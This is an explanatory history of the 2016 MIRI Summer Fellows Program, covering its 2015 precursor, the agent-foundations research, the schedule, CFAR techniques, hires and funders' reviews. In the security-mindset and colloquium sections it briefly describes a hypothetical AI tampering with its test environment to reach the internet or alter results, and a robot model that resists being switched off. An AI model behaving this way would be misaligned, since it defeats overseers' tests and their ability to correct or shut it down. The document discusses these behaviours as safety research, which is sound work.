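# The 2016 MIRI Summer Fellows Program

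## MIRI, CFAR and the first summer fellowship in 2015

The 2016 MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a 16-day residential course for potential researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Two nonprofits ran it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on alignment, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Fourteen people attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). CFAR had run a similar program for MIRI in July 2015. The organizers explained their reasons more fully that year than in 2016, so the 2015 program is the clearest guide to the purpose of the 2016 one.

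### A small institute and its neighbor

MIRI began 2015 with three researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016). Donors gave it about $1.58 million that year. Soares left research to become executive director in June and, in *Introductions* (2015), named a larger research team as a top priority.

MIRI entered 2014 with open problems to work on but "very few people available to do the work", according to its *2014 in review*. Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time as late as mid-2014, and that the summer 2015 events were meant to "loosen our talent bottleneck".

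A stronger version of the claim appears in CFAR (2017), a set of case studies on its alumni. Soares judged there that MIRI had been "heavily talent constrained from 2013-16" and that, had one of its researchers not joined, it would most likely have had a smaller team rather than hired someone else. CFAR wrote the case studies to show its own impact, so they should be discounted somewhat. Soares also gave donors a slightly different account at the time. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015), he warned that MIRI would soon be unable to hire without more money, and said that the first $250,000 would pay for one to three researchers, among them the most promising people from the fellows program. The two statements are broadly compatible, because MIRI could already afford one more hire, possibly two, and was raising money for further hires because it expected to find candidates that summer.

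MIRI paid CFAR to find them partly because the two groups had common roots. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR to 2011, when Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, took on the problem that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk. A week-long "minicamp" that spring grew into a separate nonprofit, which held nine of its main workshops in 2014. The workshops taught what CFAR calls applied rationality, practical techniques for reasoning, planning and settling disagreements. In one technique, goal factoring, a person lists the goals an activity serves and looks for other ways to meet each.

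CFAR's ordinary workshops had already helped MIRI recruit. Fallenstein had been reluctant to leave a PhD program for MIRI. According to CFAR, after a workshop in July 2013 Fallenstein used goal factoring to work out what felt so bad about leaving, found that the downsides were fixable, and took the job. Jessica Taylor, who had been planning to do machine learning research at Google, spent much of a January 2015 workshop on the career question and joined MIRI that August. Taylor put the chance that the move would never have happened without the workshop at between 10% and 50%. These two cases don't establish that the training caused the hires, but they may help explain why MIRI would try a longer program with the same aim.

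People liked CFAR's workshops, but its staff wanted to show that the training could get someone working directly on an important problem that was short of skilled people. They made this their central goal for 2015, and MIRI's shortage gave them a chance to try it. They later said they had mostly dropped their other declared goals for the year to get the fellowship done.

### What a new researcher would have to learn

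MIRI wanted recruits for a research program it later called agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of how an idealized agent should reason and decide. It released the agenda in December 2014 under another title. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed the agenda in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second one.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) base their case for the work on the limits of testing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes a search algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator. Its design instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than its testers could find many such solutions, so good behavior in the laboratory would be weak evidence about behavior outside it. Soares and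 Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal account of the problem an intelligent system is supposed to solve, before anyone had such a system.

They took chess as their model, a game that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 no machine could play, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. There was no comparable description of ideal general reasoning.

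The computer scientist Michael Littman thought this work was premature, and compared proposals for specific safety mechanisms to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. MIRI raised his comparison in an interview with another researcher. Soares and Fallenstein partly agree, since application has often come before theory. But they reply that the order matters more where mistakes can kill people, and that they chose problems almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they chose well, and someone who sides with Littman will see much less value in a summer school on the subject.

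The agenda also covers tolerance of programmers' errors and the learning of human values, but most of the problems that looked tractable, including decision theory, concerned reliable reasoning. A computer program that chooses between two actions is deterministic, so it can produce only one output, and asking what would happen if it produced the other means asking about a mathematical impossibility. MIRI's researchers call a sound way of answering such questions a theory of logical counterfactuals, and they did not have one. Bourgon reports that in 2015 Scott Garrabrant, then a graduate student in mathematics, proposed a conjecture linking counterfactuals to the lengths of proofs, and that Sam Eisenstat showed that both the original and a revised version were false.

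Andrew Critch, a CFAR cofounder who joined MIRI that September, had a more encouraging result about cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both betray. Critch proved that a wide range of programs with limited computing resources can cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation if each can read the other's source code.

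Self-reference creates a different problem, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection. An AI system that designs its own successor has to trust reasoning it cannot check step by step. A 1955 theorem of Martin Löb makes this difficult. It shows that if a formal system proves the statement "if P is provable here, then P is true", the system also proves P. A system that proved such a statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods, and the same trouble arises when it tries to prove that a successor using the same rules is reliable. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial way around this in 2015. They specified an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, so long as none can put off a task by delegating it forever.

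### Logical uncertainty and the Benford test

Logical uncertainty is the easiest of these problems to show with numbers. It concerns the probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not help because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a reasoner whose beliefs respect the basic constraints of logic cannot be uncertain about logical facts. Such a reasoner must give every theorem probability 1, including those whose proofs would take longer than the age of the universe to find.

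Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for doing better. Their test uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation:

- 3↑3 is 3³, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high.

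The statement "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" is false for n = 1 and n = 2, as the digits show. A computer with unlimited time could determine whether it is true for n = 3, but Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know.

A good guess is still possible, because every number in the sequence is a power of 3. The first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for the digit 1 is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103. Six of the first twenty powers of 3, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1. A reasoner with no time to compute the digit and no other clue should therefore assign a probability of about 0.301 to the first digit being 1. Formally, a program passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for these statements converge to log₁₀(2) as n grows.

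A programmer can pass trivially by writing the number 0.30103 into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a harder version, in which the program must find the right probability p for any infinite sequence of statements whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. Let a program k bits long pick out some of the statements by a quick rule, and let r be the share of provable ones among the first m it picks. The sequence counts as coin-like if r always stays within c·k·√(log log m)/√m of p, for some constant c. A real coin would almost surely stay within such a bound. The bound means that no short, fast rule can select a batch of statements that is true noticeably more or less often than p.

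They then gave an algorithm that passes, a formal version of what a person does with the powers of 3. To judge a new statement, it tries a range of candidate probabilities. For each candidate, it goes through short programs that sort the statement into a reference class, and others that pick out part of that class as a challenge. Within each overlap, it counts how many of the already settled statements were provable. It then chooses, roughly, the candidate for which every challenge can be met by some simple reference class with a matching track record.

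The result holds only in the limit, so a program could give absurd answers to the first billion statements and still pass. The claim that 0.301 is the best answer for 3↑ⁿ3 is also an assumption, since nobody has proved that the first digits in this much sparser sequence have no pattern that a fast program could exploit. And the algorithm learns frequencies without necessarily respecting logic. If a reasoner knows that a computation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, its probabilities for the two outcomes should sum to at most 1. MIRI had a second algorithm for constraints of that kind, but Bourgon writes that the two approaches "seemed to preclude each other". No method handled both until *Logical Induction* came out in September 2016.

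### The July 2015 program

Problems like these require mathematical skill and comfort with questions that nobody has yet stated properly. Salamon, then CFAR's executive director, published a call for participants on April 28, 2015. The three-week program, run by CFAR and funded by MIRI, would take place from July 7 to July 26 and aim to improve participants' ability to do technical alignment research.

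Attendance was free for anyone with an invitation, and people in exceptional financial need could get some or all of their travel paid. Applicants signed up for an admissions interview. Salamon said the organizers would look for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but they set no formal prerequisites. They expected a mixed group, and planned to have participants teach one another and to split them into sections where their levels differed too much.

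Salamon's call promised to push participants as far as possible in four skills. The 2018 call, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, repeats that sentence and lists CFAR's applied rationality techniques first, followed by clear thinking about the foundations of AI and other "philosophically tricky problems". The 2015 list may have differed. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) describes the program as one to teach mathematicians and AI researchers "some AI alignment research skills".

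Salamon called the program a last-minute idea and said it would run only if the organizers found at least 14 good participants. One reader objected that by late April most people had already made their summer plans, and another suspected that the best candidates were the most likely to have done so. Salamon agreed with the first point and said the organizers had considered waiting a year. But the number and quality of applications were good, and Salamon soon announced that the program would go ahead.

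Salamon's main reason for not waiting was that AI risk had recently become a respectable subject, and that nobody could have planned such a program a year earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and in January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico had brought leading AI researchers together with the small groups that worried about long-term risk. A reader asked why this should matter, since most of the likely applicants had surely been interested already. Salamon replied that many people in the "high-math community" who would have been harder to reach before had become interested, and some of them had applied. Salamon added that CFAR, which wanted to appeal to a broad public, could now run a program for MIRI with less awkwardness about its brand. Salamon also admitted to a general willingness to try things on short notice. The first minicamp had started that way,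 and CFAR had come out of it.

The number of participants is unclear. Neither Bourgon's review of the year nor CFAR's case studies give a figure where they mention the program, though the case studies name three participants: Garrabrant, the Berkeley logic student Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and Eric Bruylant, who later joined a startup building an online discussion platform. Salamon's condition suggests at least 14. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), which credits the 2015 program with several hires, describes the 2016 edition as "smaller and more focused". That would put the first group above 14, unless "smaller" referred to the program's length, which MIRI was then planning to cut from three weeks to two.

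## Dates, participants and schedule in the organizers' records

MIRI announced the 2016 program on March 28, about twelve weeks before it began. Salamon's 2015 call had given two weeks less notice. MIRI published a short recap on August 2. CFAR published less. It listed the fellowship in *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, it does not seem to have published an annual review for 2016, though it had for the previous two years.

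In its announcement, MIRI described the fellowship as a workshop for building problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, a crash course on its current projects, and a "high-intensity research retreat" where MIRI staff and possible collaborators could get to know each other. MIRI connected this last purpose with the hires it had made after the 2015 program. In the recap, MIRI again mentioned recruiting but called the training the primary focus. The two aims are easy to combine, since working on an open problem with someone for a few days probably reveals more about them than an interview would.

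The program was free, and MIRI gave every fellow room and board. It offered some attendees help with travel.

The organizers described their intended audience slightly differently. CFAR wanted people with strong math backgrounds who were interested in technical AI safety research. MIRI referred to computer science researchers in the recap, and to both AI scientists and mathematicians in its newsletter of July 5 (MIRI 2016). MIRI also wrote in the newsletter that CFAR ran the program, but in the announcement, the recap and *2016 in review* (2017) it said the two groups ran it together. Joint management fits the schedule better, because a good part of the program depended on MIRI's researchers.

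The fourteen participants ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors, but MIRI did not say how many were in each group. MIRI began 2016 with six researchers, so the group was small enough for individual meetings. MIRI did not name any fellow or instructor in the announcement or the recap.

### Counting the days

The announced dates, June 19 to July 3, span 15 days counting both ends, but MIRI described the program as 16 days long in its recap. The extra day is probably July 4, which CFAR listed as the end of the fellowship.

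The phases that MIRI listed in the recap add up to only 14:

| Phase, in order | Days |
|---|---|
| CFAR retreat | 4 |
| Rest day | 1 |
| Course in MIRI's research agenda | 2 |
| Joint work on research topics | 3 |
| Day off | 1 |
| Forecasting practice, one-on-ones, security mindset discussions, planning | 3 |

The other two days may have been for arriving and leaving. If the fellows arrived on Sunday, June 19, and left on Monday, July 4, the 14 days would fit exactly in between, and the end date in MIRI's announcement would be the last working day. This is a guess, since MIRI did not date the separate phases.

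The program had twelve working days, excluding two days off. CFAR's retreat took four of them, and the course and joint research together took five. Four days is a lot of time for general reasoning in a program meant to prepare people for mathematical research, and it shows how seriously MIRI took CFAR's claim that such training helps researchers.

### The CFAR retreat

MIRI did not list what CFAR taught in those four days. The best evidence comes from Benson-Tilsen, the Berkeley logic student who attended in 2015. In case studies CFAR published in January 2017, Benson-Tilsen credited CFAR techniques including double crux, trigger-action plans and goal factoring with improving their research. CFAR was therefore teaching these techniques around 2016, and the June 2016 retreat may well have included them, but no 2016 timetable confirms it.

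Double crux is a way of handling disagreements. Each person looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. They then try to find one they share. Suppose one researcher wants to spend the week on decision theory and another on methods for training neural networks. The first thinks that safety methods designed for today's networks will fail on much more capable systems, while the second expects them to carry over. Each would switch projects if they changed their mind about this. They can now discuss whether the methods will carry over, a narrower question whose answer would settle how to spend the week.

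Sometimes no shared crux exists, because people hold a view for several reasons and giving up one would not change their minds. Soares nevertheless thought the technique had helped MIRI's researchers work together. Garrabrant found a new way to frame a research question by using internal double crux, a version of the technique for conflicts within one person's thinking.

Goal factoring, which Fallenstein had used when deciding whether to leave a PhD program, suits decisions about what to work on. A graduate student might keep up a side project for the publication, the company of a coauthor and the pleasure of the subject. After listing these goals separately, the student may find that a different project would provide the first two and that an evening a week is enough for the third. The student also has to check whether the new plan feels acceptable, since reluctance can be a sign that the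 list is missing a goal.

A trigger-action plan links a specific cue to a specific response, such as "When I write the word 'clearly', I will stop and prove the step." A person can notice that cue and rehearse the plan, whereas "I will be more careful with proofs" has no cue to notice. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions.

CFAR also reported that Taylor used focusing, an introspection technique, when stuck on a research problem. Taylor would ask why solving it had seemed possible, and the thoughts that came up often showed a way forward. These accounts show how a mathematician might use the techniques, but they are weak evidence about how much the average fellow gained, because CFAR chose whom to profile.

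### The course and the research days

After a day of rest, the fellows spent two days on MIRI's research agenda. In its May newsletter, MIRI (2016) had announced that half of its team would work on specifying goals and guarding against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. The fellows may have studied this new program as well as agent foundations, but MIRI mentioned only one "research agenda" in the recap.

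Research on logical uncertainty was also changing quickly. In the same newsletter, MIRI listed two new papers on it, one about learning from patterns when answers can arrive after very long delays. *Logical Induction* followed in September. MIRI did not say in the recap whether the fellows had seen an early version.

The fellows then spent three days working together on research topics, in a format that MIRI compared to its research workshops. The format probably resembled the weekend workshops MIRI had held earlier that month at a separate colloquium. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes short opening talks, after which the participants listed topics and split into small groups that they could leave or re-form. These workshops were meant to produce new work and start collaborations, so nobody presented finished results. MIRI did not list the topics that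 the fellows chose.

In 2017 CFAR advertised a successor, the *AI Summer Fellows Program*, which, like the fellowships of the two previous years, would include CFAR's course material, content on alignment research and time for joint research. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* has a similar outline and also lasts 16 days, from August 9 to August 24.

### Forecasting and the security mindset

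After another day off, the fellows spent the last three days meeting MIRI researchers one-on-one, planning future research and collaborations, and practicing what MIRI called "Tetlock-style forecasting". Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who ran tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Forecasters using this method assign probabilities to questions with clear answers and deadlines, and later score themselves.

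The usual method is the Brier rule. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Tetlock's tournaments added the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

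The rule rewards honesty. If the event's true probability is q, a forecaster who reports p can expect to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes that an event is 80% likely should therefore expect a score of 0.16 from reporting 80% and 0.20 from reporting 100%. The 100% forecast will do better on most questions, because the event usually happens, but its occasional misses worsen the average score by more than its hits improve it.

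Most questions about world events take weeks or months to resolve, so the fellows could not have learned much from them in three days. They may have used questions with quick or already known answers, but MIRI gave no details and reported no scores.

MIRI did not explain its security mindset discussions either. The term comes from computer security, where it refers to the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail. If customers can reset a forgotten password by naming a childhood pet, a designer with this habit checks not only that the reset works but also who else might know the pet's name. Attackers search for the one case the designer overlooked, so a system that works in every case the designer thought of can still fail.

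Alignment researchers borrow the idea because a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal may search as hard as an attacker would. The circuit that became a radio was a solution its designers hadn't considered, though nobody was attacking them. Jim Babcock had applied similar reasoning to testing in a talk at the colloquium on June 2. People will need to run experiments to find out whether very capable AI systems are safe, but a misbehaving system might tamper with the test environment to reach the internet or alter the results. Researchers would therefore have to secure the test before they could trust its outcome.

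The analogy is limited because a burglar already wants to get in, whereas alignment researchers disagree about whether an AI system would have any motive to defeat a test. Someone who doubts that such motives will arise will find the security mindset less useful here.

### The colloquium and the workshop for machine learning researchers

The colloquium at which Babcock spoke was a separate event. MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held it at MIRI's Berkeley offices from May 27 to June 17, 2016, and it ended two days before the fellowship began. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, but they came and went, and a typical talk or workshop day had about 15 people. Each of the four weeks had a theme:

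- transparency, or how people can understand what an AI system is doing
- robustness and tolerance of errors
- specifying what people want
- systems that have to deal with other agents

MIRI's two counts of the sessions differ but probably describe the same program. MIRI reported 17 talks and four weekend workshops in its recap, and 18 talks and three weekend workshops in its annual review. The event page lists 17 colloquium talks, plus one that Tom Dietterich gave at the first workshop, which would make 18. It also lists four workshops, but the last took place on a Friday.

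According to MIRI, one of the talks that prompted the most discussion was by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley, on designing a robot that lets people switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot tries to maximize the human's reward but is unsure what the human wants. Suppose the robot considers an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and shutting down is also worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the average rises to 5, so the robot does better by letting the human control the switch.

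The argument depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgment. A robot that is certain of what the human wants learns nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell showed that if the human makes even slight mistakes, such a robot will either resist correction or be useless.

MIRI covered the fellowship and the colloquium in one recap, so details about the colloquium can be mistaken for details about the fellowship. Both the positive feedback and the complaint that the event needed more structure came from people at the colloquium. MIRI reported no feedback from the fellows. The recap lists the named speakers, including MIRI's Taylor and Critch, as colloquium speakers, which is not evidence that they taught the fellows.

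CFAR for Machine Learning Researchers, or "CFAR for ML", came later, from August 30 to September 4. CFAR ran it without MIRI, for students and researchers in machine learning and AI. It consisted of a four-day applied rationality workshop and one day of discussion about the long-term effects of AI. It had no course in MIRI's agenda and no days of joint research.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program is easy to confuse with CFAR for ML because of a grant. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, recommended $111,757 for CFAR. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* leaves open whether the money was for the MIRI fellowship. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, reproduces the project summary, in which CFAR proposed a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students. The grant paid for the CFAR for ML workshop.

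## Written research, hires, alumni accounts and funders' judgments

MIRI's later papers and hires, former fellows' accounts, and a major funder's opinions could indicate whether the 2016 fellowship trained better researchers or found MIRI new colleagues. Much of the evidence from these sources concerns the 2015 program, whose alumni had had an extra year to use what they learned.

### Papers and forum posts

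MIRI credited no paper or forum post to the 2016 program in either its recap or its review of the year. In the review, MIRI mentioned the program only in a list of events, along with six research workshops.

MIRI's recap listed ten topics of work and discussion from the colloquium, several of them only conversations, so MIRI was evidently willing to report unfinished work. It reported none from the fellows, which is some evidence that they produced little research. But the fellows had three days for research and had come mainly to learn, so they might have written nothing publishable even if the training had worked well.

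In a newsletter the autumn after the program, MIRI named three new posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where its researchers and collaborators posted technical results. One came out of Jessica Taylor's work with Ryan Carey, who had joined the staff in September. Another was an index of decision theory posts by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a fellow in 2015. The third concerned logical induction. MIRI did not connect any of them with the summer program, and their timing alone doesn't establish a link.

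Logical induction, MIRI's main result of 2016, grew out of work that Scott Garrabrant led in late 2015, according to MIRI. Before the 2016 fellows arrived, people at the colloquium were already applying MIRI's recent advances in logical uncertainty to decision theory. *Logical Induction* has five authors, two of whom, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, attended the fellowship in 2015. The fellowship's clearest link to a published result therefore comes from the 2015 program.

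The method treats a reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement proves true. The main requirement is that no trader using a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

If the market prices "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" at 60 cents each, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, since the computation cannot output both. If the market keeps charging 50 cents for each statement in the Benford test, about 30% of which should be true, a trader who sells a share in each one will pay out about 30 cents per share on average and keep 20. If either mispricing lasted forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A market that meets the requirement must therefore learn both logical constraints and statistical patterns in the long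 run. MIRI's two earlier algorithms had each learned only one of these.

### Hires

MIRI credited the 2015 program with one full-time and two part-time researchers. Garrabrant, who joined that December, is presumably the full-time one. Benson-Tilsen, who worked with MIRI as a research associate while a graduate student, may be one of the part-time researchers.

MIRI published no such count for 2016. The best candidate is Abram Demski, then finishing a computer science PhD at the University of Southern California. In a strategy update three days after the recap, MIRI (2016) wrote that Demski had agreed to join the research team after "participating in our CSRBAI and MIRI Summer Fellows programs". CSRBAI, the colloquium, took place only in 2016, so MIRI probably meant that year's fellowship. But it did not give the year or say whether Demski attended as a fellow or helped to teach.

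Even if Demski was a fellow in 2016, he already knew MIRI. He had been a research associate there for the previous year and had written a paper on logical uncertainty with Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Soares. Two weeks together might have settled a hiring decision that was already close.

The evidence for other recruits is weaker. In the same update, MIRI announced that Carey would become an assistant research fellow and that Mihály Bárász would join later. It said Carey had already been collaborating on its machine learning research, and it did not link either hire to the fellowship. MIRI (2018) named five new research staff for 2017: Demski, Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. It did not say how it had found them. Eisenstat was disproving Garrabrant's conjectures in 2015, so MIRI knew of that work before the 2016 program.

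MIRI had seven technical research staff in September 2016 (MIRI, 2016) and seven the following March, when it was aiming for about ten. Possible reasons include a shortage of good candidates and a lack of money. MIRI's fall fundraiser fell short, and in its autumn newsletter MIRI told donors that it needed another $160,000 to go ahead with its plans for 2017. It said it was in a good position to try out several potential hires if the money came in. Some of them could have been fellows, but MIRI did not name them.

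### What former fellows said

CFAR's January 2017 case studies contain the most detailed accounts by people who attended the fellowship, but all three fellows in them attended in 2015. When the case studies came out, people who attended in 2016 had had only six months to change course.

CFAR chose alumni whose work related to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), especially AI safety. It then compared what each person had done with guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. The guesses matter because many of these people were already interested in AI safety, and CFAR deserves little credit for any career that would have gone the same way without it.

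Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student at UCLA before the program. With a year of the PhD left, Garrabrant was deciding between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics, and the program led Garrabrant to choose MIRI. Garrabrant finished the PhD in five months and credited people at the program with making MIRI seem exciting and encouraging an unusual graduation date. Garrabrant guessed that joining MIRI half a year later was the most likely outcome without CFAR, but that the postdoc was also possible.

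On that account, the gain was most likely six months of one researcher's time, with some chance of much more. If, for illustration, there was an 80% chance of the six-month delay and a 20% chance of a two-year postdoc first, the expected gain would be a little under ten months. That is a real benefit to a team of six, but much smaller than the whole career implied by a simple count of hires.

Benson-Tilsen was also interested in AI safety before attending, but had expected to need several more years of education before contributing. Benson-Tilsen realized through the program that there was no need to wait for permission, and also credited CFAR with instilling a habit of examining how the research was going and giving a better view of the big picture.

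Eric Bruylant recalled arriving with ambitious plans and leaving with new skills and contacts, and guessed that the change probably would not have happened without CFAR. While in the Bay Area for the program, Bruylant heard about Arbital, a discussion-platform startup, from its cofounder Alexei Andreev. Bruylant got back in touch in early 2016 and joined the startup as community architect, responsible for building up Arbital's user base.

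These accounts are specific enough to be useful. Garrabrant's dates, for instance, are consistent, since the program ended in late July and MIRI's new researcher started in December. The guesses about what would have happened otherwise are much harder to check. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, thought CFAR's existence had raised the chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but warned that these numbers might not be well calibrated. The profiles are also selective, because a fellow whose work didn't change after the program would not have qualified for one.

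None of the three credited the technical course, possibly because CFAR was asking about its own influence. They described decisions, confidence, contacts and, in Benson-Tilsen's case, better research habits. Their accounts don't show how much the fellowship taught anyone about alignment, or whether a few weeks in the same house as MIRI's researchers would have done as much without the classes.

In its 2017 impact report, CFAR scored increases in alumni's expected impact on a scale from 0.1 to 10. Its AI-focused programs, which included the fellowships, scored about 3.3 times as high as its ordinary workshops. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because the fellowships admitted people who already wanted to work on AI safety. CFAR found that previous involvement in its wider community predicted larger gains, and that people who worked at MIRI or similar organizations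 had the largest gains on average, so a program that selected such people would score well even if it taught them little.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had less reason to flatter either organization. It gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality* dates to July 2016. Most of the money was for workshops and improving CFAR's operations, and $120,000 was for a European summer program for mathematically gifted high school students.

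Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected. It made the grant partly because CFAR seemed able to draw talented people into work on AI risk, citing the 2015 fellowship as one example. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

After deciding on the grant, Open Philanthropy finished a separate evaluation of MIRI that left it with a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of helping MIRI recruit, though it was still quite unsure. It had become more doubtful that recruits' research at MIRI would do much good, but had not changed its mind about whether the 2015 program found researchers.

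The evaluation covered five results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, to help show what one more hire might contribute. Garrabrant, the best-known recruit from the 2015 fellowship, was first author of three of them: two papers from April 2016 and the then unpublished work on logical induction.

Two technical advisers read each of the four written works. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had less potential to reduce risk than other research it might fund. Its advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training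 of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was an exception, and its outside reviewer found it technically impressive.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought its judgment might be wrong, because few people were clearly qualified to assess such unusual work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also expected the money to increase the number of technical people working on AI risk.

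### MIRI's reply and the larger grant

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms generally reasonable. But it argued that the two April papers were important steps because they led directly to logical induction. The outside reviewers had not seen that result.

Soares responded to particular criticisms in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One adviser objected that a system could meet MIRI's long-run standards and still be certain today of something it had not proved. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which fixes a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He thought MIRI could add more by working on problems that did not suit existing fields.

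Soares traced much of the disagreement to two questions: how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human AI system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first. Soares thought aligning such a system without that understanding would be very hard, and was more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could make a difference to which kind came first. Someone who shares both views has a much stronger reason to want more people trained in agent foundations.

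Soares had also written down predictions before the reviews came in. For one of the April papers, Soares gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find it middling, and 20% each for good and bad. For the other, Soares gave only an 8% chance of a good review. MIRI expected a cool reception whether or not it had made real progress. If that expectation was right, the reviews are weak evidence against the research. But research that deserved its poor reviews could be defended in the same way, so the predictions do not count for much in MIRI's favor either.

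A further review changed Open Philanthropy's position somewhat. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It said the increase was largely due to a very positive assessment of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

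By the same reasoning, Garrabrant's early arrival should look more valuable, since CFAR described Garrabrant as primarily responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction. This doesn't make the 2016 fellowship look more valuable unless it led to a comparable hire. Open Philanthropy listed new MIRI hires from the program among the questions it wanted to follow up on, but all the recruiting it cited in support of the CFAR grant was from 2015.

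### The programs that followed

CFAR and MIRI continued the series as the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2017 and 2018, then returned to the original name in 2019 for what they called the fifth annual program. MIRI now invited programmers as well as mathematicians and computer scientists (MIRI 2019).

MIRI's own research had moved in that direction in 2017, when, according to MIRI, it started projects that relied much more on programming and experiment. Agent foundations had required recruits whose research taste was extremely close to MIRI's, while the new projects could take on more good mathematicians and engineers. MIRI also ran a separate trial for software engineers that summer, which led to one hire. From early 2017 it increasingly kept its results private, so publications are a poorer guide to what later fellows may have contributed.

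MIRI's next notable fellowship was on a different subject, technical governance, which studies how governments could monitor and restrict AI development. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications in December 2025. The program would last eight weeks, pay $1,200 a week and take place mostly online after a first week in Berkeley. Fellows would spend seven weeks on a project with guidance from MIRI's staff. One suggested project was to find out which hardware signals reveal that a group of chips is training an AI model, even when the owner is trying to hide it. Another was to analyze the US president's legal powers to halt AI development.

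MIRI ran a fellowship in summer 2026, according to its *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, and has no current plans for another in the near future. One of the fellowship's main goals was to find full-time staff, whereas in 2016 MIRI put training first.
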